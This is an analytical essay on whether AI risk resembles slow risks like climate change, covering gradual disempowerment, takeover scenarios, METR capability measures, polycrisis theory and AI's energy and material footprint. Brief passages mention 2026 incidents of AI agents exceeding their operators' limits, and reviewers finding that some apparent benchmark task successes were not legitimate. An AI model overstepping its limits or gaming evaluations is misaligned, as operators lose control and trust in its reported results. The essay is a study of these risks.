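The main objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh treats the public as largely passive, as do Kulveit and colleagues. In his reading, they include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out negative feedback, which would slow it. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes by Hollywood writers over the use of AI. He also expects different paths in Europe, China and the United States because their laws and institutions differ.

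This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and argues that society has an ability to correct itself, which then declines. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance directly and argue that it would be hard to sustain because economic, political and cultural pressures would reinforce one another.

Jedlička's historical examples don't settle the matter either, since the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as he partly acknowledges. Still, he is probably right that a global loss of influence would not be smooth. Strikes, new laws and political conflict could stop it in some countries, but they could also make it more violent. He suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious social disruption before the technology arrives.

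### The objection from AI's speed

AI capabilities have been improving much faster than the climate or the world's population is changing. A common measure of this improvement comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

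Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, puts the doubling time of this horizon since 2023 at about 129 days (95% confidence interval: 104 to 158 days), or about sevenfold growth a year. METR's original estimate, from March 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. Population momentum, by contrast, operates over decades.

The most recent measurements are less certain. According to Metavert, METR's data gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, down from the roughly 14.5 hours first reported, after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It lists no published horizon for several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The measure therefore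 can't show whether the four-month doubling continued through 2026.

There are other limits:

- The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals that a computer can score. AI agents do worse on messier work.
- The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, not from employees who know it well.
- At least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were not legitimate when reviewers checked them, according to Metavert.
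- When METR (2026) introduced the current set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some older ones were no longer available.

These problems are too small for AI to count as a slow risk. Even if the true doubling time were twice as long, the horizon would still grow by a factor of more than two and a half each year.

AI risk can grow slowly even if AI capabilities improve quickly. The accumulative hypothesis and gradual disempowerment concern how much society depends on AI and how well its institutions work, and both can change more slowly than the technology. Suppose that every year a government department hands software a tenth of the decisions its staff still make. After ten years, software makes about 65% of the department's decisions. The software may have been good enough to make all of them in the second year, but contracts, laws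 and staff habits slow its adoption. Meanwhile, people who know how to do the work without it retire, so taking decisions back gets harder.

This dependence can accumulate over years or decades even when the technology behind it improves every few months, which is enough to fit the definition of a slow-developing risk. It would still develop faster than climate change, where emissions have been building up since the industrial revolution.

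But organisations may not keep adopting AI slowly. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up adoption, and AI could remove some of the obstacles by helping to redesign the organisations that use it. The greater uncertainty is whether AI will automate AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies this as the central question about how fast AI will advance, because AI systems could then develop their own successors. Some researchers expect this feedback to compress years of progress into months or weeks. Others expect the speed-up to grow gradually, which would give people years to see the change coming. If the first group is right, Bales's assumption that society can keep up fails, and the slow routes may never have time to unfold.

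The word "slow" is somewhat confusing here. In Bostrom's classification, a slow takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. A moderate takeoff might look gradual to an AI researcher, but it would be much faster than population ageing.

### What evidence could separate the hypotheses

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, societies should become less able to handle shocks as AI spreads. Later outages, market failures or disinformation campaigns would do more damage than earlier ones of similar size, and recovery would take longer. The slower recovery would resemble the critical slowing down that scientists look for in ecosystems near a threshold. To test this, researchers would need to compare places that adopted AI at different speeds, because trust in government or the reliability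 of infrastructure can decline for many other reasons.

Decisive risk depends much more on what the most capable systems can do, what goals they pursue and whether their developers can stop them. A takeover might happen while courts, markets and elections are working normally, so healthy institutions would be evidence against accumulative risk but not against decisive risk. Evidence that developers can reliably control highly capable systems would weaken the decisive hypothesis, but would have little bearing on harm from systems that do exactly what their owners want.

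Most current testing concerns fast dangers. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and notes that leading AI companies typically test their models for capabilities relevant to sudden loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These standard tests don't cover gradual loss of control, so a lack of positive test results is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

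Loss of human influence to AI is difficult to measure. Researchers would have to tell harmful loss apart from useful assistance and find the point at which it becomes critical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice small losses of control until people had already given up their authority. The paper suggests studying the same systems over time, but only after researchers define disempowerment more clearly.

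Research has begun on whether AI disempowers individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with language models for signs of disempowerment, such as a distorted view of reality or value judgements that are not really the user's own. Taking a model's advice doesn't count by itself. Individual disempowerment could lead to a wider loss of human control because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. Evidence from conversations can show that individuals are being disempowered, but not that institutions are slipping out of human control.

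The 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their operators' limits don't clearly favour either hypothesis. They show that control can fail quickly, without a long social decline beforehand, which makes the start of a decisive scenario easier to believe. But people recovered from these incidents, whereas a decisive catastrophe would be permanent.

These incidents would support the accumulative hypothesis only if each left society less able to handle the next, which could happen if they exhausted security teams or damaged public trust. If companies and governments instead respond with better safeguards, the incidents will have strengthened response capacity, which is the kind of negative feedback Jedlička describes. The most useful evidence would be how well organisations handle later incidents, rather than the number of incidents alone.

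### Which AI dangers are slow, irreversible or neither

The table classifies AI dangers by speed and permanence, using the arguments and evidence above. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Danger | Slow build-up? | Hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, if adoption takes years or decades | Probably, once people lack the income, skills or legal power to regain control |
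| Extreme concentration of power | Often, though a coup could be sudden | Possibly, if rulers no longer need human soldiers and officials |
| Loss of public trust | Yes | Partly; institutions can rebuild it, but slowly |
| Job losses | Either fast or slow | Often not, if new work or redistribution replaces lost income |
| Sudden AI takeover | Not necessarily | Yes, if it succeeds |
| Pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen | No | Deaths are permanent, but society might recover |
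| Most cyberattacks and accidents | No | Usually not |

Among AI risks, gradual disempowerment most resembles climate change, and some forms of power concentration are similar. But the case that these risks are irreversible is weaker than it is for species extinction or carbon dioxide emissions. Nobody has observed an economy or a state that no longer needs human labour, so the claim that people could not regain control of one rests on reasoning about incentives.

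The AI risks in frameworks that list AI beside climate change are not necessarily slow. The misaligned superintelligence in Torres's framework would do irreversible harm, as species loss does, but the harm might build up faster. The harm from military software in the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report might be neither slow nor irreversible, since armed forces can usually withdraw a faulty system, though they can't undo a war it helped to start.

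## How one risk can worsen or relieve another

AI could make climate change, biodiversity loss or population change more or less dangerous, whether or not AI is itself a slow risk. One risk can affect another in six main ways, which the word "linked" doesn't distinguish. Several of the examples below come from *Global polycrisis* by Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), a paper on how crises in different systems become entangled.

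1. Two risks share a cause. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the sanctions that followed, disrupted both energy and food supplies.
2. One risk triggers another. Warming, like forest clearance, can start a pandemic by bringing people into contact with unfamiliar animals.
3. One risk makes another more severe. A harsh winter does more harm if the power fails.
4. One risk weakens the capacity to respond to another. In 1977, a bomb at an airport in the Canary Islands forced airliners to divert to a smaller one on Tenerife. Parked planes blocked the taxiway there, so crews had to taxi along the runway. Two jets collided, killing 583 people.
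5. Two risks worsen each other in a feedback loop. Economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders win power, and they cut ties with the world economy, which usually makes the turmoil worse.
6. One risk reduces another. When Russia cut energy exports to Europe, the winter of 2022–23 was unusually mild, probably in part because of climate change, and Europeans needed less heating.

Weakened response capacity is a special case of greater severity, but it is worth separating because an exhausted government copes worse with almost every hazard. A power cut, by contrast, makes a cold spell worse but has little effect on a crop disease. For the same reason, Bales built his model of an AI polycrisis around weakened response capacity.

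### Interaction and correlation

When two disasters both happen, the interaction between them is:

interaction = combined harm − (harm of A alone + harm of B alone)

Suppose a drought alone would kill 10,000 people and an epidemic alone would kill 6,000 (invented numbers). If both strike in the same year and kill 22,000, the interaction is 6,000 deaths, because the separate tolls add up to only 16,000. If they kill 13,000, the interaction is −3,000. A negative interaction may mean that one disaster relieved the other, but it may also mean that some frail people would have died in either one.

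One risk can also change how often another occurs. Averaged over many years:

expected harm = (chance of A × harm of A alone) + (chance of B × harm of B alone) + (chance of both × interaction)

Suppose the drought and the epidemic each have a 10% chance in any year, and the interaction adds 6,000 deaths when both strike. If the two are independent, both strike in 1% of years and the average is 1,660 deaths a year. If a shared cause makes both strike in 5% of years, while each still has a 10% chance overall, the average rises to 1,900. With no interaction, the average would be 1,600 in both cases. Correlation alone makes both the worst years and the quiet years more common, but leaves the average unchanged. A triggering link raises the overall chance of the second disaster, so it adds to the average even when the interaction is zero.

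Correlation is also weak evidence of a causal link. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of metronomes on a sliding platform, which soon tick in unison because the platform passes energy between them. Metronomes on separate tables can also tick together for a while by chance. Someone listening couldn't tell the two cases apart without looking for the platform. The World Economic Forum publishes yearly maps of global risks, but Lawrence and colleagues point out that the lines on them show which risks are likely to appear together, not whether one causes another.

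Two risks can also interact without being correlated. An earthquake hit Zagreb in March 2020, during Croatia's first COVID-19 lockdown. The two events were unrelated, but the earthquake forced people under orders to stay apart to leave damaged buildings and gather outside.

To measure directly how two disasters interact, researchers would have to compare places that suffered both, only the first, only the second, and neither. They can sometimes do this for local droughts and epidemics. But there is only one atmosphere and one world economy, so for global risks they have to rely on expert judgement, causal models and partial comparisons from history.

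### Slow stresses and sudden triggers

The French theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined "polycrisis", the term Bales applied to AI, in the 1990s. It became popular in January 2023 at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Lawrence and colleagues tried to turn it from a buzzword into a theory. They define a crisis as a sudden event, or series of events, that significantly harms many people in a short time. In a global polycrisis, linked crises in several global systems, such as food, energy or finance, significantly worsen humanity's prospects.

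In this model, a crisis needs both a slow stress and a sudden trigger. Stresses build up over years or decades and weaken the processes that keep a system stable, while triggers take days or months. In the ball-and-cup picture, the crisis starts when a trigger knocks the ball out of its cup and ends when the ball settles, either in its old cup or in a new one. If it settles back into a cup that stress has made shallow, another crisis is likely.

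The 2008 financial crisis fits this model well. Banks around the world had bought complex securities based on overvalued housing, and they depended heavily on one another's finances. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. *Are we headed toward a "polycrisis"?* (Drezner, 2023) traces one of the links that followed. The Reserve Primary Fund, an American fund that savers considered very safe, had invested some of its money in Lehman. After the collapse, it had to price its shares below a dollar, which investors had thought almost impossible, and credit markets seized up. Few observers had expected this. Central banks ended the crisis by rescuing large banks, cutting interest rates and lending huge sums.

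Lawrence and colleagues describe three ways that crises in different systems become connected. A common stress can weaken several systems at once, as when population ageing strains both hospitals and the economy. Domino effects spread in one direction, from one system to the next. In a feedback loop, the effects return to the system where they began. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) explains how to diagram domino effects and feedback loops.

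One of the paper's loops involves climate change:

- Economic turmoil brings nationalist leaders to power.
- These leaders cooperate less with other countries, which weakens action on climate change.
- More extreme weather drives people to migrate to richer countries.
- Some voters there react by supporting nationalists, whose policies add to the turmoil.

Lawrence and colleagues say that this spiral is not inevitable. Even if every step is real, the loop might not run out of control. If the turmoil starts at 10 units and each trip around the loop adds 40% as much as the one before, the total levels off at about 17 units. It grows without limit only if each trip adds at least 100% as much as the one before. The paper doesn't estimate the strength of its loops, so a closed circle of arrows in a diagram is evidence that turmoil could amplify itself, but not that a collapse is coming.

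Climate change, biodiversity loss and population ageing fit this framework as stresses. AI fits less clearly. Lawrence and colleagues say it is transforming the world's information system, with uncertain effects on jobs, decision-making and security, but they don't include it in their worked examples.

The framework is also poorly suited to harm that lasts because a system is stable. The paper notes that slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering for centuries without being crises in its sense. A permanent dictatorship that used AI to prevent any challenge would not be a crisis either, although it would be an existential catastrophe. The crises that led to it would count, but the worst harm would come after they ended.

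### How the global system amplifies hazards

Most work on polycrisis concerns disasters much less severe than a global catastrophe. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) apply similar ideas to the worst outcomes. They argue that researchers have paid too much attention to hazards and too little to the global system, meaning the worldwide network of economic, political and cultural relations on which most people depend.

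On this account, a catastrophe happens when a hazard meets a vulnerable system. Some hazards, such as asteroids, come from outside the system, but people inside it create many of the most worrying ones, including climate change, nuclear weapons and advanced AI. They do so partly because they gain from it. A company profits from selling fossil fuels or getting ahead in AI, while everyone shares the danger.

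Amplification occurs when a hazard does much more damage than its direct impact alone. In March 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal, costing billions of dollars in lost trade. People's reactions can also amplify a hazard. When food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which usually pushes prices up further.

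Arnscheidt and colleagues name three trends that they think have made the world more vulnerable to catastrophe:

- Countries, companies and infrastructure are more closely connected.
- There is less diversity, for example in the crops people grow and the companies that supply them.
- People depend more on advanced technology, and the knowledge needed to live without it disappears.

Connections between systems can relieve a small shock but worsen a large one. The effect has been compared to tying 100 ladders together along a wall, which makes each ladder less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade similarly reduces the harm from a local drought, because a country with a bad harvest can buy grain abroad. But if several major exporters have bad harvests in the same year, importers suffer even if their own harvests are good.

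This makes the claim of rising vulnerability hard to check. Deaths from natural disasters have fallen a great deal over the past century even though the population has grown, which suggests that societies now handle ordinary shocks better. Societies could still have become more vulnerable to rare, very large shocks, but the fall in deaths doesn't show that they have. The paper's evidence is mostly about the trends themselves, such as the rise in air passengers from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019.

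The last part of their framework is latent risk, a danger that exists now but becomes active only if conditions change. For example, governments could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If the spraying stopped suddenly, perhaps because of a war, temperatures would rise very quickly. The war and the warming together would be far worse than either alone, but nobody would see the danger while the spraying continued. Similarly, people have already burned most of the easily accessible fossil fuels. This does not harm an industrial society that can drill deep wells, but it could prevent survivors of a collapse from industrialising again.

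Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can hide who is responsible. Just 78 fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and only a few companies lead in AI. They also acknowledge that a framework built around hazards striking a system can work poorly when hazards move slowly or trigger one another. This is a serious limitation for studying climate change, species loss and gradual disempowerment, which don't strike at a particular moment.

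### Ord's risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the term "existential risk factor" in his book *The Precipice* (2020). An interviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books wrote that risk factors "won't bring about humanity's demise" but could make people much more susceptible to threats that would. The usual example is conflict between great powers. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* treats it as one because it affects several existential risks. For instance, rival governments might build more dangerous weapons, or cut corners on safety in a race to develop AI.

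Ord measures a factor's contribution by comparing total existential risk today with what it would be if the factor were as low as possible. To use invented numbers, if the total over the next century is 10%, and would be 9% without any threat of great-power war, that threat contributes one percentage point. This is more useful than asking whether war could cause extinction directly, because a factor that could never kill everyone may still add more to the total than an unusual hazard that could.

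However, the contributions of different risk factors can't be added together. Distrust between governments makes great-power war more likely, so removing both would probably reduce total risk by less than the sum of their separate contributions. The concept of a risk factor also has no obvious limit. Public indifference to existential risk would count as one, and it might affect nearly every such risk. To decide how to address such a broad factor, people would still have to look at the particular dangers it makes worse.

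### Three layers of defence

A simple model shows how a risk factor can increase the chance of extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops disasters from starting, response stops them from spreading worldwide, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover. A disaster causes extinction only if it gets through all three:

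extinction risk = chance that a disaster starts × chance that it then spreads globally × chance that it then kills everyone

In this illustration, a long economic decline weakens response and resilience but has no effect on prevention:

| | Disaster starts | Spreads globally | Kills everyone | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decline | 10% | 20% | 25% | 0.5% |
| After the decline | 10% | 30% | 35% | 1.05% |

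The risk more than doubles, even though disasters start no more often and there is no new hazard. Weakening one layer multiplies the risk by 1.5 and weakening the other multiplies it by 1.4, so together they multiply it by 2.1.

In the model, halving any of the three chances halves the extinction risk, so money for safety is best spent on the layer where halving is cheapest. The chance that a large asteroid impact becomes a global disaster is close to 100% and hard to reduce, so it makes more sense to look for asteroids in advance or prepare ways of growing food afterwards. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect that a large enough budget will usually be best spent across all three layers.

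Each chance in the formula depends on the disaster having passed the previous layer, and ignoring this makes the estimate too low. Suppose the world is in good shape half the time, when a disaster has a 10% chance of spreading globally and then a 10% chance of killing everyone. The other half of the time the world is in bad shape, and those chances are 30% and 40%. Using the averages, 20% and 25%, would again give an extinction risk of 0.5%. The correct answer is 0.65%, because disasters that spread globally mostly do so in bad times, when people are also least able to survive them.

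Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that they did not model interactions between layers or between risks. Such interactions could increase or reduce risk. In one of their examples, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment but might also make it harder for a malicious group to carry out an attack. The formula also covers only extinction. For a permanent loss of human control, the last term would have to be the chance that people never regain control, which is even harder to estimate.

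Because the layers protect against many hazards, strengthening them to address one risk can also reduce others. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, argues that a civilisation that prevents or handles lesser catastrophes will have more resources, better coordination and more foresight if it ever faces an extinction-level threat. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord says that humanity's survival over about 2,000 centuries may partly reflect general resilience that would help against new dangers. But it may also just mean that events such as large asteroid impacts are rare, and that rarity would offer no protection against hazards people create.

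Preparing for one catastrophe can also leave people less ready for another. *No Place to Hide?* (2026) compares how well different regions could withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks. Geographic isolation, food self-sufficiency, good government and decentralised systems help against several of them, but many of these qualities conflict with one another. Australia is resilient to the widest range of scenarios, but it would still need trade and cooperation with other countries.

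### Objections to "polycrisis"

Drezner's article, published a year before the paper by Lawrence and colleagues, responds to an earlier version of their theory. He accepts that an interconnected world may be vulnerable to interconnected disasters, but concludes that the term polycrisis "distracts more than it adds". He thinks much of the concern is really about climate change. He also worries that charts full of arrows make a polycrisis look unavoidable, which discourages people from trying to prevent one. He adds that the current combination of crises is not new, since the First World War was followed by an influenza pandemic, severe inflation and democracies that turned inward.

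Drezner's best argument is that people who warn of a polycrisis describe global systems as too complex to predict, yet assume that crises in those systems will make one another worse. His counterexamples are Europe's mild winter and China's "zero Covid" policy, which damaged the Chinese economy but also reduced its demand for goods when other countries were struggling with inflation. He adds that markets often correct themselves, as when the 2021 shortages of shipping containers and computer chips turned into gluts.

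These cases show that nobody should assume an interaction is harmful, but they don't show that helpful interactions are as common or as large as harmful ones. They also cover only a year or two, while the stresses in the theory build up over decades. A helpful interaction doesn't make the crises harmless either. Europe's mild winter reduced the damage from Russia's energy cuts, but Europeans still had to deal with the energy cuts and climate change.

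Lawrence and colleagues also reject Drezner's criticism that polycrisis is a new version of Thomas Malthus's theory that population growth would outrun the food supply. They say this wrongly portrays them as overemphasizing population growth and scarce resources. Their objection is fair for the 2024 paper, which gives at least as much attention to finance, politics and global connections.

Other critics say the idea of a polycrisis hides root causes. Lawrence and colleagues cite Sial, who argues that it obscures the capitalist interests behind the world's problems. This criticism has some merit, because a diagram with twenty crises and arrows in every direction can make everything look equally responsible and leave it unclear who is to blame. But an explanation can include both root causes and interactions. If the pursuit of profit drives both carbon emissions and a reckless race to build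 AI, researchers can add it to the diagram as a shared cause and look for evidence of it.

Homer-Dixon writes in *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, a reply to critics, that people in the political centre and on the right call polycrisis just a fancy buzzword. The criticism is correct when people use the word to mean only that many things are going wrong. A claim that everything is connected can't be tested, because almost any event would fit it. The concept is useful only when someone names two risks, explains how one affects the other and says what evidence would show that the explanation is wrong.

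Homer-Dixon argued for decades that scarce resources would lead to more violence between countries, but Drezner says research has found little support for this. Lawrence and colleagues cite newer work on the narrower question of when and how climate-related disasters add to the risk of armed conflict. Researchers can check the answer against places where a disaster struck and no fighting followed.

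## AI, climate change and biodiversity loss

AI affects the climate and nature through power stations, mines and farms, which researchers can count. Climate change and ecosystem damage could also make AI more dangerous through their effects on politics and public institutions, which are much harder to observe. Each link is classed as measured if someone has observed the effect, modelled if someone has calculated it from assumptions, or conjectured if someone has only described how it could work.

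### Electricity use and emissions

Data centres are buildings full of computers that store data, run websites and, increasingly, train and run AI models. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, estimates that they used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency raised this to about 1,000 TWh in its yearly outlook in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The projection has been fairly stable, as the base case in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) was 945 TWh.

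These totals cover all data centres. Electricity use at AI-focused ones grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030. Asianet Newsable reports that AI facilities account for about 75% of the total increase. These figures imply that AI-focused data centres used very roughly 175 to 195 TWh in 2025, or 36% to 40% of the total. The split is inexact because some AI runs in ordinary data centres.

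Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If growth stayed at 50%, electricity use would rise more than sevenfold over the same period. The IEA expects a slowdown because advanced chips, power equipment and grid connections are in short supply. Its projection therefore depends on those shortages lasting, and it says demand after 2030 could be higher than its central case.

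AI's energy demand has kept growing despite greater efficiency. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video or running an AI agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Total demand is therefore hard to estimate from the energy used by a single query.

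In the April projections, data-centre emissions double to around 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 2% of emissions from electricity generation. Global energy use emits roughly 38 billion tonnes a year, so 350 million tonnes would be about 0.9% of the current total. The doubling implies that data centres account for a little under 0.5% now. AI's share would be slightly under 0.2% if its electricity is as clean as that of other data centres.

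The November outlook has emissions rising by 70% by 2030, as Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports. Since electricity use doubles over roughly the same period, emissions per unit of electricity would fall by about 15%. Location makes a large difference. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, which relays a report in the *Guardian*, gives the IEA's expected sources of power in 2030:

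- In the United States, natural gas supplies about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres.
- In China, coal supplies about half.
- In the European Union, renewables supply nearly 70% of the electricity for all data centres.

Even the figure for 2025 is partly an estimate, because technology companies don't publish full data on their energy use, though some publish their total emissions. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) note in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that Google's total emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, and that Microsoft reported a 29% rise since 2020. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't separate AI from other activities.

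Estimates that count only emissions from electricity also leave out those from making the hardware. Mistral, a French AI company, attributes 11% of the emissions of one of its models to hardware. For BLOOM, an earlier language model, researchers put the share at 22% of development emissions. If these shares were typical, including hardware would raise the estimates by about 12% to 28%. The upper figure is probably too high for most models, because BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where electricity is mostly nuclear and therefore low in carbon, so hardware makes up more of the total.

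AI's current contribution to climate change is small but growing quickly. Developers in the United States are planning gas-fired generators beside their data centres, and the IEA thinks that 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas generation could be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Gas plants usually run for decades, so these could keep emitting long after today's AI models are obsolete.

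### Cheaper fossil fuels and higher consumption

Oil and gas companies use AI to interpret seismic surveys, choose where to drill and predict when equipment will fail. In 2019 Microsoft said its technology could help ExxonMobil produce up to 50,000 more barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025 in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. Burning that much extra oil and gas would emit roughly 6 to 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The production figure is Microsoft's forecast for its own product.

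The effect on global emissions is harder to work out. If AI let one company sell 100 more barrels of oil, and the slightly lower price led other producers to pump 60 fewer (invented numbers), people would burn only 40 more barrels. Using AI in extraction probably does raise global emissions, since cheaper extraction tends to raise consumption, but the size of the increase is conjecture.

AI could also raise energy use by making economies grow faster. The IEA modelled this and found that the extra growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. Energy demand would rise by less than economic output because most of the growth would come in office-based services and rich countries, where extra income adds relatively little to energy use.

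A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency makes something cheaper or easier, so people use more of it. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, illustrates this with self-driving cars. One study found that automation reduces a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average, through better fuel economy. But people who can read or sleep on the way may accept longer commutes, and empty cars drive between passengers. Another study estimated that household car travel would rise by 2% to 47%.

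A simple calculation shows why the size of the rebound matters:

change in emissions = (1 − 0.21) × (1 + increase in travel) − 1

Emissions fall by about 19% if self-driving cars increase travel by 2%, but rise by about 16% if travel increases by 47%. Emissions stay the same when travel rises by about 27%, which is well within the estimated range, so self-driving cars could reduce or increase emissions. When manufacturing and infrastructure are included, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8% more than ordinary electric cars. These figures all come from models, because self-driving cars are still too rare for anyone to observe their effect on national travel.

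### How much AI could save

In *Green and intelligent* (2025), Stern, Romani and colleagues estimate that AI could reduce emissions from power, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035. They assume that AI makes wind and solar power more productive, improves alternatives to meat and dairy so that more people buy them, and speeds up the move to electric and shared vehicles. At the high end of the estimate, more than half of the reduction comes from meat and dairy.

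These savings would be 9 to 15 times the 350 million tonnes that the IEA expects data centres to emit in 2035. Achieving 11% of the low estimate would offset the data centres' emissions. That is a good reason not to judge AI's effect on the climate by its electricity use alone.

But the comparison is between emissions that companies are already producing and savings that depend on what other people do. A better plant-based burger cuts emissions only if people buy it instead of beef. AI can help a grid operator handle more wind power, but somebody still has to build the turbines and power lines. It is also hard to know how much of a saving to credit to AI, because falling prices and government policy would have caused some of it anyway.

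The IEA's own estimates are lower. Its 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that wide adoption of existing AI tools could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. It didn't count the food sector, which explains part of the difference. In 2026 the IEA estimated that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use. AI-driven growth could add 1% to 4% to energy demand, so the savings and the added demand could roughly cancel out.

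Both IEA estimates of savings assume that energy companies overcome the barriers to using AI. In an IEA survey, the companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier. Limited access to data is another. Policies that make electricity data open cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption.

AI has produced measured energy savings at individual sites. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. Google's total emissions still rose in the following years as the company expanded.

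A more basic objection is that the biggest obstacles to cutting emissions may not be technical. Kemp (2023) argues in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, that existing fossil fuel infrastructure and the industry's political influence have caused the most delay, and notes that renewable energy is already cheap. If he is right, AI that makes clean technology slightly cheaper would cut emissions less than the estimates suggest, because price is no longer the main obstacle.

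### Minerals, water and land

AI's hardware first affects nature through mining. A standard server weighs about 16 kilograms and contains roughly 1.4 kilograms of aluminium, 1 kilogram of copper, 60 grams of tin and about a gram of gold, according to figures that Schön and colleagues collected. Strip mining for aluminium ore destroys tropical forest. In Bangka Belitung, an Indonesian province that produces much of the world's tin, studies found less biodiversity, poorer water quality and higher mortality on coral reefs.

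This damage has been measured, but most of it isn't due to AI. Building 20 million such servers in a year would take 20,000 tonnes of copper and 1,200 tonnes of tin, or about 0.1% and 0.4% of the world's annual mine production. AI's demand would be higher, because AI servers need more metal than standard ones and the calculation leaves out cooling systems and power lines. Even several times as much metal would be a small share of world production, although a single mine can destroy the only habitat of a local species.

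Forecasts of mineral demand often combine AI with other causes. The Mail & Guardian reports a warning from the UN Environment Programme and the International Science Council that demand for critical minerals will grow fourfold by 2040, which would put more pressure on biodiversity and strengthen calls to mine the deep sea. This forecast includes demand from both digital technology and the shift to clean energy. Batteries and power grids need large amounts of these minerals, so much of this pressure comes from efforts to limit climate change.

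Chip factories and data centres also need water. Schön and colleagues cite two estimates of how much water chip factories withdraw worldwide. One, based on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, is less than 200 billion litres in 2022. The other, based on European factories, is 450 billion litres in 2024. The first may be lower because factories in Taiwan, where water is scarcer, recycle more of it. Both estimates are around a hundredth of 1% of the fresh water that people withdraw each year, and they cover chips for every purpose, not just AI.

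Water use that is a small percentage of the global total can still cause serious local harm, because nobody can easily move spare water from Norway to a dry valley in Arizona. A large chip factory can use up to 38 million litres a day. Researchers would need to compare withdrawals with the water available in each river basin to see where the damage is worst.

Some of the largest data-centre sites cover several square kilometres, and building on them removes local habitat. Farming is a far larger cause of biodiversity loss, and occupies nearly half of the world's habitable land. AI's effect on how people farm could therefore matter much more to nature than the land its data centres occupy.

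### Farming and conservation

Precision farming uses sensors and software to apply water, fertiliser and pesticide only where crops need them. A drone that sprays only infested plants can reduce pesticide use on a field, and farmers can measure the reduction. Pérez-Ortiz argues that the wider effect could be harmful. Few small farmers can afford the equipment, so larger farms may buy them out and plant single crops over bigger areas. These monocultures support less wildlife and tend to need more pesticide. Both effects could occur, but the regional one is largely conjecture.

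AI that raises farm yields could also either help or harm nature. Farmers who produce more on each hectare may leave more land wild, or they may clear extra land because farming has become more profitable.

AI has had clearer successes in conservation. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues used machine learning to detect ships in more satellite images than people could have searched by hand. They found that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems.

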